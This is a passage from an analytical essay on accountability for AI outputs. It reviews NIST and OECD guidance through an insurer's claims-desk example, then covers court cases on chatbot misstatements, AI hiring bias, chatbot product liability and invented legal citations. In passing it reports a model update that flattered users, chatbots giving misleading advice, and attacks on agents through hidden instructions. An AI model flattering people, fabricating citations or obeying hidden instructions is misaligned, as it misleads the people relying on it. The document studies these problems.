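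However, the profile has no suggested actions for MAP 3.5 (human oversight) or GOVERN 2.3 (executive responsibility). MAP 2.2 has two, but both concern where a system's data comes from and which networks it connects to, not how people should oversee its output. NIST explains that the profile reflects a working group with four topics: governance, the origin of content, pre-launch testing and incident disclosure. NIST may add more provisions later. For now, the profile describes the problem of over-reliance clearly but gives an insurer worried about it rather little help with organising the review.

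The profile gives more useful guidance on suppliers. Generative systems combine data, models and software from many sources, which NIST says can make it hard to trace a fault to any one source. It suggests contracts that set quality standards, let the customer evaluate the supplier's processes, and clearly assign liability and responsibility for incidents. NIST also advises customers to ask for notice of serious incidents, decide who is responsible for the response, rehearse it, and avoid unusual contract terms that may "amplify or defer liability in unexpected ways".

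This is as close as the profile comes to assigning liability, and it leaves the supplier and the insurer to settle that in their contract. A large insurer may be able to negotiate, but a small one will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The claimant has no say in the contract.

NIST also labels each group of actions with the AI actors it considers relevant. GOVERN 3.2, on oversight roles, is labelled only "AI Design", and MAP 2.2 only "End Users". The labels show whom a provision concerns, and NIST cautions that they don't all apply to every action. The MAP 2.2 label therefore doesn't mean that adjusters must document Version B's limits themselves.

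### Tracing one refusal

Suppose the supplier updates the model, and Version B starts refusing every claim that involves a shed. The supplier announced the update and had warned that the model could misjudge ambiguous facts. The insurer's testers ran the release tests, which included only two shed claims. The executive had accepted a failure rate of 8 per cent, and the overall rate is still below that. An adjuster approved the bicycle refusal while working at the pace her manager set.

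If the insurer kept the evidence in the table, an investigator could reconstruct all of this and recommend more sheds in the test set. She could not use the framework to determine who should answer to the claimant, because everyone did their assigned tasks. She also could not use it to determine liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm.

NIST could not have set liability rules in the framework, because voluntary guidance cannot create a legal duty. It also deliberately kept the framework neutral between legal systems so that organisations can use it under any of them, and it notes that the relationship between risk and accountability differs between cultures, sectors and legal systems. A fair criticism is that none of the framework's 72 statements makes a named person answerable for a system's outputs, as opposed to the tasks around them. The insurer can add this itself, for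 example by making the head of claims answerable for every refusal, whether an adjuster or a model drafted it. That would also make it harder to shift the blame onto the adjuster who had three minutes to read the letter.

A second gap is that NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. It advises organisations to follow existing rules in their sector and, where there are none, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It also warns that a supplier may have a different risk tolerance from the organisation using its system, may measure risk differently, and may not disclose how it measured.

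Suppose the supplier accepts invented clauses in up to 1 per cent of letters, while the insurer accepts them in no more than 0.1 per cent. With 200,000 claims a year, the supplier's standard would allow 2,000 letters with invented clauses and the insurer's would allow 200. A model that produces 1,500 would meet the supplier's standard but far exceed the insurer's limit.

NIST has no rule for whose risk tolerance should prevail, but some of its provisions imply a partial answer. Under MANAGE 1.1, an organisation determines whether deployment should proceed, and under MEASURE 2.6 it shows that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. If the risk is unacceptable, NIST says deployment should stop until the organisation can manage it. The insurer can therefore refuse to use the model, or add its own check for invented clauses. It cannot make the supplier improve the model, and if every supplier's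 model is much the same, an insurer that refuses will have to work without one.

This calculation does not include the risk tolerance of the people who would receive the 1,500 letters. NIST acknowledges that the norms of communities and policymakers can influence an organisation's risk tolerance, but the organisation still sets it. This may not matter much for invented clauses, which the insurer has its own reasons to avoid, but it matters more for wrong refusals, which can save the insurer money.

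### The case for a voluntary framework

NIST wanted a framework that any sector could apply to any AI technology, which is a reasonable defence of its vagueness. A minimum catch rate that suited household claims would be far too low for drug doses and needlessly strict for film recommendations. General statements can also stay useful for longer than detailed rules. For example, MANAGE 3.2, which calls for organisations to monitor the pre-trained models they build on, fits Version B well, although NIST published it only weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

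The drawback is that very different practices can count as using the NIST framework. One insurer might plant errors, retest after every update and give a duty manager the power to suspend the desk, while another might adopt a few statements from Govern and write a policy document. A regulator or business customer would learn more by asking an insurer which of the 72 results it has achieved and what evidence it has than by asking whether it uses the framework. NIST offers a "current profile" for recording what an organisation does now and a "target profile" for what it aims to do, but doesn't require anyone to write or publish either.

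There is some evidence that organisations use the framework, but little that it works. On its main web page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST points readers to examples of organisations that use and build on it. To know whether the framework reduces harm, we would need to compare such organisations with similar ones that don't use it. In 2023, NIST left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness to future work and encouraged users to check periodically whether it had helped them.

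An insurer could use a drill to test whether assigning responsibility under MANAGE 2.4 helps. It could plant a fault in a test copy of its AI claims desk, such as refusing all claims that involve sheds, and time how long staff take to notice and suspend the copy. If the time falls from three weeks to two days after the insurer assigns responsibility, the provision has probably done some good. One drill before and one after would be weak evidence, though better than a completed form.

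NIST says that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives, which depend on commitment from senior management. For example, documenting an oversight role will not slow down adjusters whose manager judges them by letters per hour. NIST adds that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges, depending on their capabilities and resources. An insurer with thirty employees can hardly assign a separate person to every row of the table, and it is likely to give up independent testing first.

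### The revision

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary*. NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its future work in slides for a March 2026 meeting, and in August its overview page still described a revision in progress. NIST had not published the revised framework by December 2026.

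Most of the provisions on responsibility don't concern the three subjects. The exception is GOVERN 3, whose heading is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. GOVERN 3.2, on roles in human oversight, comes under this heading though its wording doesn't mention diversity. NIST could keep the provision and move it, but an insurer whose procedures cite it by number should expect to update them.

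GOVERN 3.1 is at greater risk of being cut, because it calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk. NIST's definition of diversity includes discipline, experience and expertise as well as demographics. If NIST deleted the whole statement, it would also remove a reason to include an experienced adjuster when engineers decide how to test Version B.

NIST may change more than the plan requires. The new version number should be the first sign of how much, since NIST changes the first digit only for major revisions and would call a minor one 1.1. The framework's name could change too, now that NIST is adopting the term "super intelligence".

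### A profile for critical infrastructure

In April 2026, NIST began work on a profile for operators of critical infrastructure, who are starting to use AI in office systems and the controls of physical equipment. According to NIST's *Concept Note*, the profile is meant to guide operators towards specific risk management practices, and then to help them communicate their requirements to developers and others in the supply chain. NIST invited operators, suppliers, regulators and researchers to join a "community of interest" that will comment on the work.

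The second purpose could help with mismatched risk tolerances. A power company might tell suppliers that a system that recommends switching operations must refer a case to an engineer whenever two sensors disagree. A supplier would then know the standard before signing a contract, and could meet it, negotiate or decline. An insurer could already do the same by giving bidders its limit of 0.1 per cent for invented clauses and the test it will use to check. The insurer would have a claim against a supplier that exceeded the limit only if the contract included it.

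## How the OECD AI Principles assign responsibility

Unlike NIST, the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, calls for people to be answerable for how an AI system behaves. Under Principle 1.5 of its AI Principles, everyone with an active role in building or running a system should be "accountable for the proper functioning" of it.

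The principles are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The recommendation is a political commitment without legal force, though the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to carry it out. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, supported it when ministers revised it in May 2024. The OECD recommends that these governments promote and implement the principles, and separately calls on companies and other AI actors to do the same. Principle 1.5 therefore does not bind the insurer until a government or regulator turns it into a rule.

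### Who and what the principles cover

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The system's objectives can be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after release. The OECD added "content" in November 2023 to make clear that the definition covers generative AI.

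The fraud model fits this definition because it makes predictions, and Version B fits because it recommends and writes. Version A applies conditions that people wrote and doesn't infer anything in the ordinary sense, so it seems to fall outside the definition, although the boundary isn't sharp. This is slightly awkward because "proper functioning" is easiest to define for Version A, which the principles probably don't cover.

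The OECD uses the term "AI actor", which NIST borrowed, for anyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle. That lifecycle runs from planning and data collection through building or adapting a model, testing, release and operation to retirement. The supplier and the insurer are AI actors, and an adjuster who works with the desk every day probably is too. The claimant is a stakeholder, a wider OECD term that also includes people who are only affected by a system.

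### Accountable for proper functioning

Clause (a) of Principle 1.5 covers the proper functioning of AI systems and respect for the other four principles. Each actor's responsibilities under the clause depend on the actor's role, the context and the state of the art.

Version A functions properly if its rule matches the contract and its code follows the rule. For Version B, "proper functioning" might mean only that the desk reads letters and produces recommendations without breaking down, that its failure rate stays within the 8 per cent the executive accepted, or that it was right about the bicycle, which experienced adjusters could dispute indefinitely. The OECD doesn't choose between these meanings. Its commentary, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, refers to the functioning of systems throughout their lifecycle, which suits a failure rate better than a verdict on one claim. However, the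 OECD doesn't say who should decide what failure rate is acceptable.

The reference to the state of the art helps a little. If other insurers' desks failed on 3 per cent of similar claims, an insurer still at 8 per cent would have trouble arguing that its own desk functioned properly. If every available model misjudged sheds, the insurer could argue that nobody can do better. That would excuse the model's errors, but not the decision to use it on those claims, since the insurer could have sent them to its adjusters.

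The other principles give an assessor more definite things to check. Under Principle 1.4, people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. An insurer that can't suspend its desk would therefore fall short, whatever the desk's failure rate. Under Principle 1.3, actors should provide plain information about the factors or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". They should also give people the information they need to challenge an output that harms them, and the OECD attaches no such exception to this duty. So even if the insurer can't establish what caused Version B to refuse, it should tell the claimant enough to dispute the refusal, such as the clause and the facts it relied on.

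"Accountable" means less in the OECD AI Principles than it might seem to. The OECD's commentary distinguishes accountability from liability, which concerns adverse legal consequences, and from responsibility, which can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Accountability is an expectation about conduct. It implies that an organisation can give reasons for its decisions and, if something goes wrong, acts to get a better outcome in future. Suppose the insurer discovers that Version B refused every shed claim for a month. If it explains how this happened and adds forty shed claims to its release tests, it has arguably been accountable in this sense, even if the households it wrongly refused are still waiting for their money.

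### Records and risk management

Under clause (b), AI actors should ensure that datasets, processes and decisions are traceable throughout the lifecycle, so that people can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. The lifecycle includes operation, so these decisions would include the executive's acceptance of an 8 per cent failure rate and the manager's choice of three minutes per letter. An investigator would want records of both, because they couldn't tell from a log of model versions whether the adjuster had a fair chance of catching the error.

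The OECD explains traceability more narrowly in *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, which distinguishes it from explainability and describes it as keeping records about data, such as where they came from and how they were cleaned, but not necessarily the data themselves. An insurer that kept only these records couldn't reconstruct the bicycle refusal. The purpose stated in clause (b) supports keeping more.

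This explanation appears under Principle 1.4 because traceability and risk management belonged to that principle until 2024. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes their move to Principle 1.5 as the revision's main relocation. Giardini and Fritz had already sorted AI rules from around the world into 74 kinds of requirement and matched each kind to a principle. After they adjusted the matching, the share that related to accountability rose to 32 per cent. The rules had not changed, so the rise reflects how much of AI regulation consists of duties to assess, disclose and monitor risk. The OECD previously presented these duties as ways to keep a system safe and now treats them as things an organisation has to answer for.

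The 2024 revision also added the provision on overriding and repairing systems, text on misinformation, and a reference to misuse and to uses outside a system's intended purpose. It replaced the phrase "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". The OECD gives generative AI as one reason for the revision, and mentions it specifically in connection with misinformation. Generative AI is a plausible reason for some of the other changes too. The fraud model does one thing, but a claimant could ask a chatbot based on the same model as Version B for legal advice or help with a divorce.

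Under clause (c), AI actors should manage risks systematically and continuously in every phase of the lifecycle, "based on their roles, the context, and their ability to act". Where appropriate, they should co-operate with each other, suppliers, users and other stakeholders. The emphasis on co-operation was also new in 2024 and suits products like Version B, where the company that answers the claimant's letter didn't train the model that assessed it.

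### Whether the duty reaches whoever could prevent the harm

Linking duty to ability would make it harder to turn the adjuster into the scapegoat that Elish described. Only the supplier can retrain the model, and only the insurer can add more sheds to its release tests. An adjuster with three minutes per letter can do little about either, so on this approach she has a smaller duty than the manager who set the pace.

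After the supplier's update makes Version B refuse every shed claim, each party can use the same wording to defend itself. The supplier couldn't see the insurer's claims, the insurer couldn't look inside the model, and the adjuster couldn't read the file in the time she had. These points are all true, but none is a complete defence, because the parties' duties overlap. The supplier's ability to prevent an error doesn't reduce the insurer's ability to catch it. However, the OECD doesn't rank the actors in Principle 1.5 or name anyone to decide between them, so each party risks little by blaming another.

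Organisations partly control their own ability to act. An insurer that signs a contract without update notices, or lays off most of its adjusters, can do less about a bad update than a more careful competitor. If its duty were reduced accordingly, the insurer would benefit from its own carelessness. A sensible reading would count the abilities it gave up and those it could reasonably have acquired, but the text of the principle doesn't settle whether they count.

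The drafting provides one partial safeguard, because "ability to act" appears in clause (c), on risk management, but not in clause (a). An insurer that can't repair the model may therefore have less risk management to do, but it is still accountable for the proper functioning of the desk it chose to run.

### The due diligence guidance

The OECD filled in some of the missing detail in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The OECD says that all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance, which combines the AI Principles with an older OECD code of conduct for multinational companies. The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD keeps its expectations separate from legal liability. It is not aimed mainly at an insurer that operates in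 only one country, although the OECD defines "multinational" loosely.

The guidance has six steps. A company should:

1. build responsible conduct into its policies and management
2. identify and assess the harm it might be involved in
3. stop, prevent or reduce that harm
4. track whether its measures work
5. communicate what it has done
6. provide a remedy, or co-operate in one, where appropriate.

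The OECD sorts companies into three overlapping groups: suppliers of inputs such as data, computing power and capital; companies that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems; and companies that use them. The OECD uses "deploy" to mean making a system available for use, whereas a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act is an organisation that uses one, which is closer to the OECD's third group. An insurer that buys a finished claims desk would be a user, but one that writes its own prompt and connects a rented model to its policy database may also belong to the second group, because the OECD says that group could include companies that modify existing models for their own purposes.

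This affects how much work the insurer has to do. Most of the OECD's practical examples are for developers and operators. These examples include monitoring for drift, recording known weaknesses and being able to deactivate the system quickly. The OECD mainly suggests that users identify where they use AI, find out which companies supply it, test the quality of outputs where possible and consider whether to disclose that AI informed those outputs.

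On responsibility, the guidance mainly adds a test of how closely a company is involved in a harm. As the OECD explains it, a company that causes harm should stop and put it right. A company contributes to harm if it plays a substantial part, either through activities that cause the harm in combination with those of others, or by causing, facilitating or encouraging harm by someone else. It should end its contribution, remedy its share, and press the others involved to act. A company is directly linked to a harm if the harm is connected to its products, services or operations through a business partner, and it should use its influence on that partner.

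The test might apply to the claims desk as follows:

| What happened | The insurer | The model supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's prompt tells Version B to assume carelessness if a letter doesn't mention a lock | Causes the wrong refusals | Directly linked at most |
| The supplier announces an update and warns about ambiguous facts, but the insurer tests only two shed claims | Causes the refusals, or contributes to them | Probably directly linked |
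| The supplier sells a claims product, knows that it refuses shed claims and keeps quiet | Contributes, if better testing would have caught the fault | Contributes |

The second row is the hardest to classify, but one of the OECD's scenarios helps. A company sells a customer software that monitors workers' behaviour. The customer has a record of unlawful union busting and uses the software to help decide whom to dismiss for organising a union. The seller contributes to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause it, the product lacked safeguards and the customer's record made the harm more likely. In a variation, an academic institution gets the same software for a study and then monitors its own staff without their consent. The seller did not substantially facilitate this harm, because neither the stated use nor anything about the customer made it foreseeable.

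If the supplier of a general-purpose model knows nothing about sheds, its position is more like that of the seller in the variation. That position worsens as the supplier learns more. The OECD says that a company with only a direct link can become a contributor over time if it carries on and does nothing to reduce the risk. After a year of complaints from insurers about sheds, the supplier could no longer plausibly call itself a bystander.

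The OECD's guidance addresses the problem of parties blaming each other more explicitly than the principle does. Each company should do its part, and "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others". The OECD also expects a company that lacks influence over a business partner to try to build some, for example through contract terms, the promise of future orders or joint efforts with other customers, as far as competition law allows. This resolves much of the difficulty about a company's ability to act, since an insurer can't excuse itself just by saying that its supplier ignores it.

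The OECD acknowledges that only a handful of companies develop general-purpose AI, and that other companies may find it difficult or impossible to stop dealing with them. It recommends that a company in this position report the situation internally, keep monitoring the supplier and reconsider if circumstances change. An insurer with thirty employees could do all this without changing anything about the model, but it can still control which claims it gives the model.

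Remediation means restoring people, where possible, to the situation they would have been in without the harm. The OECD's options include restitution, compensation, an apology and measures to prevent a repeat. If Version A wrongly refused a claim for $5,000, the insurer can pay it. For the bicycle claim, somebody first has to decide that the refusal was wrong, which reopens the disagreement about reasonable care. A fresh decision by an adjuster who hasn't seen Version B's reasons may be the best the insurer can offer. If the claimant still objects and the insurer is a multinational, she could complain to a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the OECD's code and handles complaints under it. These offices offer mediation and publish a final statement, but the process depends on consent. An insurance ombudsman would probably be more useful to her.

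OECD Watch's *A new OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* considers the guidance a useful resource but criticises it for failing to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. The OECD deliberately left its treatment of risks open so that the guidance wouldn't become outdated. For judgement-like outputs, a longer list of risks would help less than a method for deciding when an assessment is bad enough to count as harm. The OECD offers only general factors for ranking harms: how grave they are, how many people they affect, whether they can be reversed and how likely they are. By those factors, a month of refused house-fire claims would rank far above one refused claim for a bicycle.

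### What organisations report

The OECD also runs the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, under which organisations publish accounts of their own practices. It developed the framework at the request of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, to cover the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The framework opened in February 2025, and organisations published 25 reports that year. Version 2.0 followed in late May 2026. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* says the new version is simpler, is open to more kinds of organisation and takes account of AI agents. The new version has seven themes, including risk evaluation, transparency, and governance and incidents. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for a description, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see what they mean by it.

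Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, and 26 of the organisations build or deploy agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how their risk management covers agents across the lifecycle. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach and the other systems it connects to. At the claims desk, such an assessment would cover what happens if Version B can send a payment as well as recommend one. Tests of its recommendations alone would miss this.

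The low number doesn't prove that the other 18 organisations neglect these risks, since they may not have described everything they do. The high numbers also warrant caution, because these organisations volunteered to report and a description of a practice is not evidence that it works.

The OECD found something similar when it interviewed organisations that use agents. It contacted 74 organisations and interviewed the 25 that agreed, nine of them Japanese, according to PyTorchKR's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a Korean summary of the results. None said it had given agents unlimited autonomy. They generally restricted agents to defined tasks and required a person's approval for irreversible steps, such as making payments or deleting data. But seven years after the OECD declared AI actors accountable according to their roles, these organisations had not settled how to divide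 responsibility between organisations when an agent does something wrong. Other unsolved problems included a shortage of tools for evaluating agents and attacks through hidden instructions.

### Principle and process

The OECD wrote its principles primarily for governments, which can turn them into law, and it states that AI actors are accountable for how their systems function. NIST wrote its framework for organisations and breaks the work into tasks. Its accompanying playbook supplies questions, such as what testing an organisation has done to find a system's errors and limitations. A claims manager could start work from NIST's list, but would get little from the OECD's Principle 1.5 alone. The OECD's due diligence guidance adds practical steps. The OECD matches the first five to parts of NIST's framework, but lists no NIST provision for the sixth, remediation. NIST does want people to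 be able to appeal, but an appeal only helps the claimant if somebody has to act on the result. Neither body says what failure rate would be acceptable at a claims desk, and neither can order the supplier or the insurer to pay the bicycle claim.

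## Who answers in law for a wrong output

A court can order the insurer to pay the bicycle claim without knowing how Version B reached its recommendation. The judge will decide for herself whether pulling the shed door shut was reasonable care. If the policy covers the theft, the insurer owes the claimant the money under their contract, whether a rule engine, a language model or a human adjuster drafted the refusal.

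Legal responsibility is harder to establish for harm that no policy promises to cover. Suppose the insurer also lets Version B answer customers' questions. A policyholder asks about a damp patch on her ceiling, and Version B tells her that it can wait until spring. In January the ceiling collapses and breaks her arm. She could seek compensation through contract, negligence or product liability, but all three are harder to apply to advice than to a program that miscalculates a payment.

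### Contract, negligence and product defects

In a contract claim, the court looks at what the parties promised each other. A customer who commissions conventional software can attach the specification to the contract, and the court can then check whether a program that refuses claims of exactly $5,000 meets it. People who sell advice usually promise only reasonable skill and care. Suppliers of language models tend to promise even less, since their standard terms commonly warn that output may be wrong and that customers should check it. If the insurer sues its supplier over the damp patch, the supplier can answer that it promised only a model that generates text, and that it delivered one.

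In negligence, the policyholder has to show that the insurer owed her a duty of care, that it took less than reasonable care, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. No test can show that Version B will never give bad advice, but reasonable care has never meant excluding every error. The US judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for it in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

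B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose Version B answers 200,000 questions a year, of which 2,000 concern possible dangers such as gas or sagging ceilings. Having a person check those 2,000 answers, at twenty minutes each and $45 an hour, costs $30,000. If she catches 60 bad answers that would each have done $5,000 of harm on average, the check prevents $300,000 of harm, and an insurer that skipped it would be hard to defend. Checking the other 198,000 answers would cost nearly $3 million. If that caught 2,400 bad answers with an average harm of $100, it would prevent only $240,000, so the formula doesn't require it. Courts rarely put in figures like these, and an insurer that never measured its failure rate couldn't supply them.

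A court also has to decide what makes advice careless. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), an English court held that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. If a competent surveyor might also have told the policyholder to wait, the advice was wrong but not obviously careless, and she has to look at whether the insurer was careless in choosing, testing or supervising Version B.

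She must then prove causation. Suppose the insurer carelessly left an outdated guideline in the prompt, and Version B tells customers like her to wait in 60 runs out of 100 with the guideline and 40 without it. If removing the guideline never makes a good answer bad, it accounts for 20 of those 60 bad answers. A civil court normally asks whether the carelessness more likely than not made the difference, and for any one of those answers the chance is only one in three. Sixty injured customers could therefore all lose, although the guideline harmed twenty of them. Courts have met the same difficulty with chemicals that raise the rate of a common disease, but random sampling brings it into cases about software.

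Under product liability law, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the harm the product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. Lawyers call this strict liability. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, describes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. It can also be defective because its instructions or warnings are inadequate.

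The advice about the ceiling is probably not a manufacturing defect, because the software drew each word from the model's probabilities, as its developers intended. But working as intended is no defence to a claim that the design was bad. The policyholder could argue that a reasonable design would have passed every question about sagging ceilings to a person. This criticises the product around the model, and is much easier than showing how somebody could have trained a better model.

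She also has to persuade the court that advice can be a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten the wrong mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A US appeals court held that product liability did not extend to the ideas in the book. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. They suggested that software that fails to yield the result it was designed for might also be a product. Version A resembles a chart, while Version B's remarks about damp read more like the encyclopedia.

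### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a chatbot's false statement raised few of these difficulties. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It said that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from that answer said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

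Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the claim for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and couldn't expect people to check one part of its site against another. This was negligent misrepresentation, and he awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. (He added up the two tickets as $1,630.36 when they came to $1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to have received ten dollars too little.)

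The decision comes from a small claims tribunal, so other courts needn't follow it. Steve Hedley, a scholar of private law, described it in an email to colleagues as low-level and only superficially analysed (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision doesn't show whether it was a language model or a set of scripted answers. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, reads the ruling as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

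The case was also easy, unlike that of the damp ceiling, because the chatbot's answer contradicted Air Canada's written refund policy. The airline offered no evidence of testing, so Rivers didn't have to decide how much testing would have been enough. A company that had measured its chatbot's failure rate and caught most errors might argue that it had taken reasonable care. That argument could defeat a negligence claim, leaving the customer to bear the loss.

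### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is trying to hold a supplier, Workday, liable instead. Many employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Mobley and four other plaintiffs over forty say they applied for hundreds of jobs through it and were rejected almost every time without an interview, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. They allege that Workday's recommendation system discriminated by age, and Mobley also alleges discrimination by race and disability.

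US discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday didn't employ or consider employing any of the applicants. But in July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In her order, she contrasted this with software that applies an employer's criteria by rote. The legal argument therefore depends on a distinction very close to the one between Version A and Version B, and a supplier will find it harder to call its product a mere tool as the product takes over more of the assessment.

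In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join. In June 2026, she held that Workday could also face claims under Californian law, even from people applying for jobs outside the state, because the alleged conduct took place at its Californian headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screened people out for signs of disability or illness, such as employment gaps, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. Workday denies the allegations.

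More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those who joined. It also argues that applicants reported the same rejections and silence whether or not the employer had switched on one of the disputed features, which 112 employers had and nearly 500 hadn't. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

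No court has yet found that the software discriminated or that Workday was anyone's agent. The agency theory also rests on laws against discrimination, so it wouldn't help a claimant whom Version B had treated badly but no worse than anyone else. These laws suit AI because some of them allow claims over disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. A plaintiff can then rely on a pattern across thousands of outputs without having to explain any single one. She still needs the data, and Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records did not include it.

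Holding the supplier liable wouldn't release the employer. A Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and that its design was defective. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the company's reply that product liability doesn't apply because software is not a tangible good.

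On 21 May 2025, a federal court in Florida let most of the case continue. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), the court held that the app is a product to the extent that the alleged defect comes from its design, but not to the extent that the harm comes from ideas or expressions within it. The court also accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build its models into the app. The court declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

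This distinction between design and expression follows the one the judges drew in the mushroom case, but it is hard to apply to a language model. When OpenAI's sycophantic update flattered people in 2025, each flattering sentence was an expression, while the reward signal that made flattery more likely was part of the design. A plaintiff will describe such a fault as design and a defendant will describe it as expression, and both can be right. In the damp ceiling example, the lack of a handover to a person is clearly a design fault. The advice to wait until spring may count only as an idea if nobody can identify a design fault behind it.

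The ruling was also preliminary. The court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and considered only whether they could support a claim. It refused to send the question to an appeals court in July 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Other cases may go further. In February 2026, a California judge ordered that a group of lawsuits against OpenAI be coordinated, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Murphy, 2026). In one of them, *Raine*, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). In a separate case, Google argued in May 2026 that chatbots' changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability (*Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, Mealey's,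 2026).

### Lawyers and invented citations

When lawyers file AI-written text in court, responsibility is much clearer. In 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined two New York lawyers $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. US federal rules require the lawyer who signs a filing to vouch for it after a reasonable inquiry, so the court did not need to ask who designed the model or whether anyone could have predicted its output.

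The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such decisions, which contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline largely to better models. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

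Charlotin's 2,334 entries are decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many ended in a warning rather than a punishment. Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, examined the 587 US entries involving lawyers in October and found 116 marked as professional sanctions. Where the database gave an amount above $1, the median was $3,000. The count can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-written text that caused no trouble.

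Courts often punish lawyers more for how they respond to a mistake than for the mistake itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if her answer had been more forthcoming. The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years over repeated errors and invented citations, according to Irish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*.

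Signing works here because a lawyer can look up a case in a minute, can refuse to file, and can lose their licence. An adjuster with three minutes per letter has much less control over what she signs. Her position is closer to that of one lawyer in a Delaware case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented authorities but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

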